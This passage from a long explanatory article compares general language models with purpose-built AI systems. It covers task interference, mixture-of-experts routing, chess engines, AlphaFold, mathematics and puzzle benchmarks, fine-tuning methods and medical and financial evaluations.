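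Researchers have since applied the test to large language models, with mixed results. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, in which an already trained model learns to reproduce prepared answers, with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The paper finds much more interference between tasks in supervised fine-tuning. Prepared answers can be very unlike what the model would have written, so learning them takes large changes to many parameters, and the changes for different tasks overlap. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method the paper studies, generates several answers to each question and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. This removes much of what the gradients of different tasks have in common and leaves them almost at right angles.

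A gradient cosine near zero may hide conflict in some parts of a model that is offset by agreement in others. When *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) trained a model on mathematics and question answering together, the cosine for the whole model stayed near zero, while some modules showed steady conflict and others steady agreement. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) also found that conflict varies a great deal between modules, so it performs gradient surgery on each module separately.

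A more direct test is to train the same model on all the tasks together and on each task separately, then compare the results. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters, using GRPO on four kinds of task. The jointly trained model did clearly worse than the separately trained ones in mathematics, chat and following instructions, and slightly worse in code. This is negative transfer, even though GRPO's gradients for different tasks are supposed to coexist.

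*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found a small benefit instead. It compared a model trained on several domains with one trained on mathematics alone, giving each 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems in a 2025 mathematics competition. The broader model did better on 16 problems and worse on 11, with 3 ties. This is weak evidence by itself, since 27 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly about 44 per cent of the time. But it suggests that an average can hide gains and losses on individual problems within a single subject. The two papers used different mixtures of tasks, and they may disagree because reasoning tasks have more in common with each other than with chat.

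### When a generalist loses nothing

Shortages of data and capacity, and flaws in training, all hurt a general model. Without these problems, it would have no disadvantage, according to a theorem in Dalla Riva's *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026).

The theorem treats a language model as something that distinguishes some *world states*, the possible situations behind a text, and merges others. For example, a collection of documents might be half British and half American. Predicting spelling requires this distinction, but predicting chemical formulas doesn't. A model that has merged the two can do no better than give "colour" and "color" a probability of one half each, which adds one bit of loss whenever the word comes up. If one word in a hundred has two spellings, the average added loss is 0.01 bits per word.

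Dalla Riva calls this cost the *excess loss*. It comes on top of the loss that nobody can avoid, because even someone who knew the true state could not predict every word. In symbols, the lowest loss that a way p of sorting the states allows is

L*(p) = H(Y | C, W) + E[Σ π_x × JS_x]

H(Y | C, W) is the unavoidable uncertainty about the next token Y, given the preceding text C and the world state W. The rest of the expression is the excess. For each group x of merged states, π_x is the group's probability, and JS_x (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much the correct predictions for its members differ. E is the average over preceding texts. The excess is zero exactly when the model merges only states with the same correct predictions.

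Suppose a generalist learns an equal mixture of tasks. Its excess on the mixture is the average of its excesses on the single tasks. None of these can be negative, so if their average is zero, each is zero. The generalist then matches every specialist on the specialist's own task, because no specialist can do better than zero. A chemistry specialist that has merged British and American documents also has zero excess on chemistry, but it has a positive excess on spelling, so it performs worse than the generalist in any use that includes some spelling.

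Zero excess is possible only if the model has the capacity to keep apart every pair of states that any of its tasks distinguishes. Without that capacity, the theorem no longer guarantees that the generalist performs as well as a specialist. The calculation also assumes that the model makes the best possible use of the distinctions it has. A real model may represent a distinction and fail to apply it, and Dalla Riva treats the resulting loss as a separate quantity, which the theorem does not limit. The theorem describes what the training objective rewards, but there is no proof that ordinary training reaches zero excess.

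Training on one task doesn't reward a model for keeping distinctions that the task doesn't need, but it doesn't necessarily remove them either. A specialist made from a general model may keep many of them.

The two-town example shows how much these assumptions matter. With unlimited measurements, a general system that can store two numbers gets both averages exactly right. If it can store only one, it keeps an error of d²/4 however much data it has. With few measurements, the specialist makes errors too, and sharing information across towns may give the generalist an advantage that the theorem leaves out. The theorem is best read as showing that generality does not in itself reduce performance, so any loss must come from a shortage, such as too little data or capacity, or from training. Dalla Riva's experiments used very small networks and did not compare generalists with specialists at a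 realistic scale.

Another result in the same paper helps to explain which tasks suffer when a general model has to economise. Suppose that the model pays a price β for each bit of detail in its sorting of states. Splitting a group in two is then worthwhile only if

E[JS] > β × h(λ)

where λ is the share of the group that falls on one side of the split, and h(λ) is the number of bits needed to record the side. For an even split, h(λ) is 1. Suppose such a distinction improves predictions on one task by 0.5 bits and is useless elsewhere, and β is 0.01. A specialist keeps the distinction, since 0.5 is well above 0.01. A generalist for which this task is 1 per cent of the training mixture gains an average of only 0.005 bits, so it drops the distinction. Rare tasks are therefore the most likely to lose detail in a general model. Dalla Riva offers the price β as a simple model of pressure towards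 simplicity, and does not claim that real training follows it exactly.

### Adding capacity with mixtures of experts

A model with more parameters can learn more distinctions, but in an ordinary, or dense, network every parameter helps process every token, so a larger model is slower and more expensive to run. *Mixture-of-experts* models can add parameters without a matching increase in computation per token. In many of their layers, a large set of smaller networks, called experts, replaces a single large one. A component called the router scores every expert for each token, based on the token and its context, and sends the token to the few experts with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs. Other parts of the model, such as those that relate words to each other, still process every token.

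DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses 8 of them for any one token. GLM-4.6 uses 8 of 160, and the larger Qwen3 models use 8 of 128. Capacity can therefore grow much faster than the computation for each answer. Memory use still grows with capacity, because all the experts must be available at all times. The Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters takes up about 470 gigabytes.

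A mixture-of-experts design might also reduce interference between tasks. If medical and legal texts go to different experts, training on one leaves most of the parameters used for the other unchanged. However, the router receives no task labels. It learns where to send tokens during training, usually in a way that keeps the load on the experts roughly equal, and the experts may not specialise by subject.

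Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DBES*, measured how far experts specialise. They ran five models on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, medicine, law, finance and programming, and recorded which experts the router chose. Their *routing specialisation* is zero if the router uses all experts equally for a subject, and rises as it relies more on a few. Their *domain isolation* compares a subject's pattern of expert use with those of the other subjects, and ranges from 0 if the patterns are identical to 1 if the subjects have no experts in common.

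| Model | Specialisation, medicine | Specialisation, law | Isolation, medicine | Isolation, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

The Qwen models divide their experts by subject much more than DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.6 do, but even in the Qwen models, the experts used for different subjects overlap considerably. The active experts also change rapidly within a text. In all five models, a single expert stayed active through ten consecutive tokens less than 1 per cent of the time on average. This is far more often than chance would produce, but the models do not send a whole medical question to a fixed group of medical experts.

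The benchmark measures how a model routes tokens to its experts, and a model can separate its experts clearly but still answer badly. Wang and colleagues found that their measures correlated positively with accuracy in code and mathematics, but showed no correlation or a negative one in some other subjects. They also trained Qwen3-30B further on medical and legal text while steering those tokens towards the experts that already handled them most. Accuracy on medical and legal tasks rose from 66 to 94.48 per cent. The paper gives the absolute gain as 42.8 per cent, but the difference is 28.5 points. The rise reflects both the steering and about 4.5 billion tokens of extra training in those subjects, so it doesn't show that separating the experts helped.

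*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) is more sceptical. It sorted exam questions into nine subject areas and found a "standing committee" of experts that ranked among the most used in at least eight of them. A shared core would be expected if the subjects have much in common, and it lets one subject benefit from what the model has learned in another. But the subjects' gradients can still conflict in these shared experts, however well the router separates the rest.

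## Systems built from the start for one task

A system built for one task avoids interference because no other task uses its parameters. Its designers can also fit the architecture to the data, an advantage that a general model usually lacks. The Leela chess network, for example, always takes in 64 items, one for each square of the board, while a language model receives the position as text and has to infer which squares are next to each other.

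If a task has exact rules, a program can simulate it and check the results. A chess program can determine which moves are legal and who has won, so it can play against itself and produce as much training data as its owners can pay for. It can also try out many possible moves before choosing one. A general model could use the same methods for any single task, but someone would have to build a simulator and a checker for each one.

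These advantages have kept specialised systems ahead in chess and probably in predicting protein structures. In mathematics and abstract puzzles, general models overtook the best-known purpose-built systems within about a year.

### Chess

A chess engine combines a search with an evaluator. The search plays out possible sequences of moves and replies. The evaluator scores the position at the end of each sequence, and the search works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side picks its best move. For example, a move that wins a pawn scores well until the search finds a reply that wins the queen.

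Deep Blue evaluated chess positions with a complicated set of hand-written rules. In 2017, AlphaZero replaced such rules with a neural network that learned only from self-play. Its search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and training teaches the network to choose those moves without searching. The improved network then makes the next round of search better. Stockfish later also switched from hand-written rules to a neural network.

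The limited versions of Stockfish that QUEEN played show how much search adds to playing strength. The ratings below come from Bhaskar and colleagues, and the rating for Leela's network is given as Novaknown reports it.

| Player | Positions examined per move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 10 | 1978 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | – | 2071 |
| Stockfish | 100 | 2085 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | – | 2201 |
| Stockfish | 1,000 | 2597 |
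| Stockfish | 3,000 | 2838 |
| Leela's network | no search | 2987 |

Gemini-3.1-Pro is stronger than Stockfish when Stockfish is limited to 100 positions per move, but much weaker when the limit is 1,000. In normal use, engines like Stockfish examine millions of positions per second, according to Google. A specialist can also do very well without search. Leela's network, playing without search, is rated 786 points above Gemini, which should therefore score only about one point against it in 93 games.

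In public chess games, general models have mostly played each other. In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final of a chess tournament on Kaggle. The BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* notes that no programs designed for chess took part. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gave o3 an estimated human rating of 1686 and said the main championship for engines requires about 3000.

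The ratings have risen since then. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest rating of the general models in chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, at 2243. The site tests language models against each other and against engines with known ratings on the chess server Lichess. Carbon had played only 13 games, so its rating had a wide error range, from 2038 to 2449. GPT-6 Astra was rated 1996 after 61 games. Eubos, a modest engine that the site uses for comparison, was rated 2357 and had won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other.

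The general models' ratings depend so much on the test that it is hard to say exactly how far behind the models are. o3 has 1334 points on chessbenchllm's list, but at a low reasoning setting it reached only about 758 in *LLM CHESS* (2025), which also used a chess engine as the opponent. GPT-5.6-Sol has 1587 on the list and 2071 in Bhaskar and colleagues' paper, although both tie their ratings to Lichess. Gemini-3.1-Pro gets almost the same rating in both. These tests use weak or weakened engines, since a full-strength Stockfish would presumably win every game and the result would provide little information about the models. All of these ratings are far below those of the leading engines.

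chessbenchllm also warns that language models would probably do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting a player's systematic weaknesses.

General progress in language models doesn't reliably improve their chess. On the same list, at the "high" reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (November 2025) has 1430 points and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) has 378, a fall far too large to be explained by the margins of error. The later GPT-5.6-Sol has 1587, still below the 1643 of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model from 2023. The site does not explain these swings, but one likely reason is that OpenAI was not trying to improve its models' chess.

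### Protein structure

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, first collects similar sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein.

The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of positions. It updates the entries in groups of three because the distances between three points limit each other. If A is near B and B is near C, then A cannot be far from C. Another part of the network turns the table into coordinates. This design suits molecules but would make little sense for translating text.

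AlphaFold's training depended on a public archive of roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. It had no equivalent of self-play scored by exact rules, because no program can quickly and reliably check whether a predicted structure is right.

The usual test of protein structure prediction is CASP, a contest in which entrants predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and researchers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules.

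No general language model seems to have a directly comparable score. To compete, a model would have to produce coordinates for thousands of atoms from the protein's sequence, without calling a specialised program. In practice, a general model is more likely to use AlphaFold than to replace it. Kerry and Mishra (2025), in *The myth of the monolith*, describe generative AI as a front end to specialised systems that still do much of the work, and note that Google DeepMind offers both Gemini and AlphaFold.

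Goldfeder and colleagues treat AlphaFold as the standard example of what specialisation can achieve. They consider it very unlikely that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry would fold proteins as well as a specialist. They may well be right, but AlphaFold's success is weak evidence for this without a comparison to a general model trained with the same data and computing budget. The prediction is also hard to test because they make an exception for general systems that develop specialised parts internally. If a general system matched AlphaFold, one could always say that some part of it had specialised in proteins.

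### Mathematics

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They earned 28 of the 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of the problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the fourth.

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Its training resembled AlphaZero's. The system attempted a very large number of problems and trained on the proofs that Lean confirmed were correct, which prepared it for harder problems. The practice problems were ordinary mathematics problems that a language model had translated into Lean.

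AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a program that does geometric deduction. The program derives everything it can from the diagram. If that doesn't solve the problem, the language model proposes an extra point or line, and the program tries again. This suits geometry problems, where the hard step is often seeing what to add to the diagram.

Both systems needed people to translate the contest problems into formal language. Some solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

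An advanced version of Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, earning 35 points, a gold-medal score. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. The scores are not strictly comparable with those from 2024 because the problems were different, but the conditions were clearly harder. However, Gemini had some special preparation, including extra training on mathematical reasoning and a collection of good solutions to consult.

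OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a self-reported score of 98 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a set of problems written by mathematicians, and says the model helped to solve open problems. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry seem to have no published results on this test, which requires a final answer instead of a formal proof.

General models caught up partly by adopting the methods that had made specialised systems strong. Developers now train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and let them work for a long time on each answer. A program that checks mathematics is just as useful for training a general model as for training AlphaProof. The general model can also draw on what it has learned from textbooks and proofs written by people, and it doesn't need problems translated into a formal language first.

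The formal systems still have the advantage of certainty. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, whereas a proof in English has to be checked by a person, who may miss a mistake.

### Abstract puzzles

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles that Chollet introduced in 2019 to test how well a system handles novelty. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old answers helps little.

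In 2025, two very small networks did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with 27 million parameters, solved 40.3 per cent of the puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, with at most 7 million parameters, solved 44.6 per cent, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026).

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) designed the smaller network by simplifying the larger one. It stores the puzzle, its current answer, and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes six times and then uses them to revise the answer. It runs this cycle three times in each improvement step and takes up to 16 steps. The same two-layer network makes every update to the notes and the answer, so a full run uses it 336 times. This repetition gives the effect of a very deep network without the extra parameters.

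To see which parts of the design mattered, she trained different versions on only 1,000 very hard Sudokus and tested them on 423,000 more.

| Version | Parameters | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 55.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 5 million | 87.4% |
| With two separate networks | 10 million | 82.4% |
| With four layers and fewer repetitions | 10 million | 79.5% |
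| With self-attention | 7 million | 74.7% |
| With training on the last update only | 5 million | 56.5% |

The versions with more parameters did worse. With so few training examples, a larger network can more easily memorise them without learning the method. Self-attention, the standard way for a transformer to relate different parts of its input, also lowered the score. A Sudoku grid always has the same 81 cells, so a simpler mechanism with a fixed layout works better. Fitting the architecture to the task clearly helped here, although the best architecture for Sudoku may not be the best for ARC-AGI.

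A change in training made the biggest difference, raising the score from 56.5 to 87.4 per cent. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's training adjusted only the last two of its six updates, on the assumption that the notes would have settled by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that they had not, and instead trained the network through a full cycle of updates.

On ARC-AGI-1, the Tiny Recursive Model beat most language models of the time, including DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01 per cent of their parameters. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored 8 per cent, against 4.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

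The lead lasted only a few months. In 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, verified scores on ARC-AGI-1 of 98 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5. The general models are now far more accurate than the purpose-built systems, though still enormously larger. The comparison is not quite like-for-like, because purpose-built competition systems run under strict limits on computing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* puts them in a separate category for that reason.

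### Why some leads lasted

Chess and mathematics both have exact checkers, but specialised systems kept their lead in chess and lost it in mathematics, so an exact checker doesn't explain the difference. A checker helps any system that trains with it, whether specialised or general. ARC-AGI has a partial checker, since a solver can test a proposed rule on the example pairs.

The kind of work needed to get from the question to the answer seems to matter more. People write mathematical proofs as a series of steps in words, and general models have been trained on a great many of them. A solver can also state the rule of an ARC puzzle in a sentence and test it. A chess engine chooses a move by evaluating a huge number of positions, each very quickly, while a language model that reasons in words can examine only a few. Leela's network evaluates a position in a single pass, but it learned to do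 so from more chess than any general model is likely to have been trained on.

A model trained mainly on text learns little from its other tasks that helps with protein structures or aligned sequences, because these are not ordinary text. Kerry and Mishra report that generative tools are taking over some jobs that used to require specialised systems, such as facial recognition, fraud detection and medical imaging, yet they also state that most medical imaging systems are still specialised. Businesses may be using general models as the interface and specialised models for the analysis.

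Differences in effort may also explain the gap. AI companies have worked hard on mathematics, which they regard as a test of reasoning, and several compete on ARC-AGI. Few have a commercial reason to build a language model that beats Stockfish, since a general model could run Stockfish instead. Google, however, hopes that language models will eventually play games better than any current system. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, but if a company spends as much on chess as companies now spend on mathematics, it will become clearer how much of the gap is due to the task itself.

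### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own knowledge of a problem into a system. This helps at first, but then a simpler method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes that system. Sutton used chess and Go as examples, and argued that search and learning are the methods that have done best in the long run.

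Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's observation but reject the conclusion some people draw from it, that general models will replace specialised ones. They distinguish needing less knowledge about a task from needing less focus on it. As computing power grows, they argue, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their structures, but the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins.

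AlphaZero had no hand-written chess strategy, and Stockfish dropped its hand-written evaluation, but the strongest chess players are still systems that only play chess. Similarly, AlphaFold 3 uses a simpler network than AlphaFold 2 and has fewer built-in rules about molecular geometry, but it still trains on molecules.

Bhaskar and colleagues provide a small test of Sutton's claim about knowledge. They trained an alternative version of QUEEN that began with explanations based on Stockfish's old hand-written rules instead of ones written by GPT-5.6-Sol. It was 333 rating points ahead of the original at the start and 408 ahead after the next round of training, but two rounds later its lead had fallen to 151. Built-in knowledge helped early and mattered less as training went on, as Sutton would expect. However, the alternative explanations also drew on an engine's search, so the test does not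 isolate the effect of built-in knowledge.

Results in mathematics count against Goldfeder and colleagues' argument, because the leading systems there no longer have a specialised focus or specialised knowledge. Models that also write letters and computer programs now do better than AlphaProof did in 2024. General models have also overtaken the Tiny Recursive Model on ARC-AGI-1, even though it had hardly any knowledge of puzzles built in and already relied on learning and repeated computation.

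A mathematics-only model with GPT-6 Astra's budget might do better still, but it would miss any benefit to mathematics from learning other things, and nobody seems to have built one. Specialising is most clearly worthwhile when the task can generate unlimited training data, as chess can, and training on other tasks would help little.

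## Specialists made from general language models

AlphaFold and Leela learned only their own subjects. Developers now make most specialised language systems by taking a general model that can already read and write and preparing it for one job. The value of this preparation depends on what it adds and on how well the newest general model does the same job without it.

### What each method changes

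*Continued training* changes a model's parameters as the model continues learning to predict the next token, but on text from one field, such as medicine or law. The model picks up the field's vocabulary and facts without labelled data. Google made MedGemma, which reads medical text and images, by training its general model Gemma 3 further on medical material. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, MedGemma does only slightly worse than Gemma 3 models of the same size on general tests.

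*Fine-tuning on labelled examples* also changes the parameters, but each example pairs an input with the answer the developer wants. It is useful when a model has been trained on the subject but not on the rules of the organisation using it. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a hospital that needed to sort patients' messages by type of request. MacBERT, a language model with only 0.1 billion parameters, was trained on the hospital's own data and did better than the general model Qwen2.5-7B and the medical model HuatuoGPT-II, which had not seen that data. HuatuoGPT-II's medical knowledge, such as how the diabetes drug metformin behaves in the body, does not include how a particular hospital sorts its messages.

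*Reinforcement learning on one task* needs a way to score answers and a model that already succeeds some of the time. GRPO scores each answer against its group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. Suppose a model makes a group of eight attempts at each puzzle, and all the puzzles are equally hard for it. If it succeeds 1 per cent of the time, only about 8 per cent of the groups contain a success. At a 40 per cent success rate, about 98 per cent of the groups contain both successes and failures. This is why developers often fine-tune a model on worked examples first.

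*Retrieval* searches a private library for relevant passages and adds them to the question before the model answers, without changing the model's parameters. The model can then use and cite a guideline published yesterday. However, retrieval doesn't improve the model's ability to evaluate the passages, and the model can't use a passage that the search missed.

A *task-specific harness* changes the instructions, tools and checks around the model, also leaving its parameters as they are. Medprompt, an early example from 2023, gave the model worked examples similar to the question, had it write out its reasoning, and asked each multiple-choice question several times with the options in a different order each time. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* recounts that a general model with this harness matched or beat models fine-tuned for medicine on the standard tests of the time.

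A harness can also do the specialist work itself. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) tested RedPajama 3B, an older general model, on positions with a forced checkmate. On its own, the model found a correct move 1.2 per cent of the time. Its score rose to 21.2 per cent when Tang gave it up to ten attempts, with Stockfish rejecting each wrong move and the software then listing the legal alternatives.

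The paper presents this as a cheap alternative to training on chess, but random guessing might have done as well. Tang prints two lists of alternatives, one with 50 moves and the other with 32. Nine different guesses would find a single winning move 18 per cent of the time on the first list and 28 per cent on the second. Besides, anyone who has Stockfish available to reject bad moves can use it to find a good one. Harnesses of this kind make more sense for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

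Developers can combine all five methods, but not on every model. O'Reilly's article on small models notes that many makers of the leading models have stopped offering fine-tuning. A developer who runs an open model can also control its output directly, for instance by blocking every illegal chess move. This is hard to do through an interface designed for a chatbot.

### From chess puzzles to chess games

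Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small general model, to solve chess puzzles and called the result C1-4B. (The Tang who tested RedPajama is a different person.) Before training, Qwen3-4B solved almost none of the puzzles. Stockfish supplied the solutions, and Gemini 3 Flash, another general model, wrote an explanation of each one as if it were working out the answer for itself. Qwen3-4B first learned to reproduce these explanations for about 40,000 puzzles. It then practised on other puzzles by reinforcement learning, with a reward only when its move matched Stockfish's.

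| Model | Puzzles solved | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| C1-4B after fine-tuning only | 40.9% | 188 |
| C1-4B after reinforcement learning | 48.1% | 178 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.8% | 6,418 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.4% | 3,182 |
| GPT-5 | 76.7% | 12,193 |

C1-4B did better than its teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, which had the solutions when it wrote the explanations but not when it took the test. C1-4B also used far fewer tokens than any of the general models, about one-eighteenth as many as Gemini 3 Pro. But the two strongest general models of 2025 solved many more puzzles than C1-4B did.

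Tang argued that models like C1-4B mostly match patterns, and built a much smaller model, KinGPT, to show it. KinGPT has 25 million parameters and learned only from chess positions and their best moves. It found the right first move in 70.3 per cent of puzzles across 20 themes, against 53.6 per cent for C1-4B on a different sample from the same themes. So a good puzzle score doesn't require an ability to reason in words. However, KinGPT had trained on more than 13 million positions, well over a hundred times as many as C1-4B, so the result may reflect the amount of data as much as what C1-4B had learned.

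A second version of KinGPT learned from positions from games Stockfish played against itself. It solved only 2.2 per cent of the checkmate positions, and most of its moves were illegal. It had fewer than 55,000 training positions, so again the kind of data was not the only difference.

C1-4B lost all 32 complete games that Bhaskar and colleagues had it play against chess engines of different strengths. They also tested single moves, counting a move as a mistake if it reduced the player's expected win rate by at least 10 per cent. C1-4B avoided a mistake in 43.2 per cent of puzzles and 38.8 per cent of ordinary positions from human games. Gemini-3.1-Pro, a general model, did so in 82.5 and 89.0 per cent. Ordinary positions should be easier, since they usually allow several reasonable moves. Gemini-3.1-Pro did better on them than on puzzles, but C1-4B, which had been trained only on positions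 where one move stands out, did worse.

QUEEN, with Leela built in, avoided mistakes in 91.6 per cent of puzzles and 97.1 per cent of ordinary positions. Its explanations improved less than its moves. On a five-point scale for the correct use of chess ideas, it scored 2.76, against 3.61 for GPT-5.6-Sol, although GPT-5.6-Sol was also the judge. Each round of QUEEN's training rewarded explanations for containing better moves, but nothing corrected false remarks about forks or pins.

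### Competitive programming

OpenAI's entry in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, combined fine-tuning with a harness. The system, o1-ioi, was the general reasoning model o1 with extra reinforcement learning on programming. It wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem. The harness ran them on test inputs that the model had written, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, and ranked the groups. It then submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups, up to the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem.

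The system scored 213 points out of 600, which placed it in the 49th percentile of contestants. OpenAI estimated that submitting candidates at random would have earned 156, so the selection procedure added almost 60 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, the score rose to 362, just enough for a gold medal.

In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its next general reasoning model, o3, had scored about 396 on the same problems within the normal limit of 50 submissions, without the hand-designed grouping and ranking. During reinforcement learning, o3 had picked up its own way of checking a fast program, which was to write a simple, slow one and compare their outputs. The harness had substituted for a skill that the later model learned. The result does not show the effect of general training alone, because o3 had also practised a great deal of programming.

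General models have improved a lot since then. OpenAI entered a group of them in the 2025 Olympiad without training them specifically for the contest, and their score would have placed sixth among the 330 human contestants. A simple procedure still chose which answers to submit. A month later, in September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, while the best human team solved 11 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10.

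### Medicine

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are language-model tools that answer doctors' questions about drugs and treatments. Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health and colleagues compared the two with three general models in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores.

| System | MedQA (500 questions) | HealthBench (500 items) |
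|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

MedQA consists of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Claude and OpenEvidence differed by only three questions on it, which could easily be chance. HealthBench, which OpenAI created, measures how well an answer agrees with the judgement of expert clinicians. Even the weakest general model scored more than 14 points higher on it than the better clinical tool.

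The general models may have been trained on some of these questions. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the paper's reviewers raised this problem and that the researchers responded by adding 100 real questions from doctors. Twelve clinicians judged the answers for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written them. Three clinicians judged each answer. The general models again did better than the clinical tools, which did about as well as the AI summary in Google's search results.

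Blinding hides a system's name but not its style. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that general models have an advantage in such rankings because they are more fluent and conversational. The paediatrician Joel Selanikio, however, said he gets better answers from OpenEvidence, partly because of its layout and references.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and said the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest, because they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and it had refused. Oermann replied that they had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the results. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than general models, but the company had helped design and carry out the data collection and had paid the doctors who judged the answers. Neither study measured patient outcomes.

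The *Nature Medicine* results are good evidence about which product gave better answers, but poor evidence about whether specialisation helps, because the makers of the clinical tools don't publish which models they use. A tool based on an old model could lose to a newer general model even if medical training had greatly improved it. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* gives a similar warning about its own results, in which most medical models did no better than several general ones. MedGemma-27B was an exception and often came second.

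A fairer test compares a specialist with the general model it came from, or a very similar one. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 12 public datasets of medical images, such as X-rays, tissue slides and photographs of skin, matching general and medical models by family and size. Without further training, the medical models did better mainly on the kinds of image they had trained on, and even then not consistently.

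Zhong and colleagues then adapted the models using little compute. For models that only match images to descriptions, they trained a simple classifier on the output and left the model unchanged. For models that write answers, they used LoRA and trained the component that passes image information to the language model. The adapted general models often matched or beat the best medical models without this extra training.

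That comparison favours the general models, because only they had been trained on examples from the datasets used in the test. But a hospital with its own labelled images might face the same choice, because it could adapt a general model instead of looking for a medical one. Zhong and colleagues also adapted both kinds of model to types of image that the medical models had not been trained on, and the general models still often did as well or better.

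Medical training seems to help most with narrow questions and in small models. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5 per cent, close to the 80.2 per cent of the far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders, but was weaker at open-ended work such as planning treatment. It is also much cheaper to run. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that the most expensive model in its comparison had 500 times the computing cost of the smallest MedGemma.

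### Bridgewater's private judgements

The hedge fund Bridgewater got the opposite result to the *Nature Medicine* study, on tasks for which only it had the answers. Its investors receive far more news, research and email than they can read, so the firm trained a model to pick out what mattered. It used Tinker, a fine-tuning service sold by the AI company Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, describes six tasks, including deciding whether an article would interest a senior investor, whether a central bank document hints at future interest rates, and where the standard text at the end of an email begins.

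With simple instructions, versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50 per cent. Instructions written by Bridgewater's experts raised this to the mid-70s, and automatic methods for improving the instructions added nothing. The best general model reached 78.2 per cent. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies it as GPT 5.5. The fine-tuned model, based on the open model Qwen3-235B, reached 84.7 per cent, making about 30 per cent fewer mistakes than the best general model. It cost 13.8 times less to run per task.

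The training method mattered almost as much as the decision to specialise.

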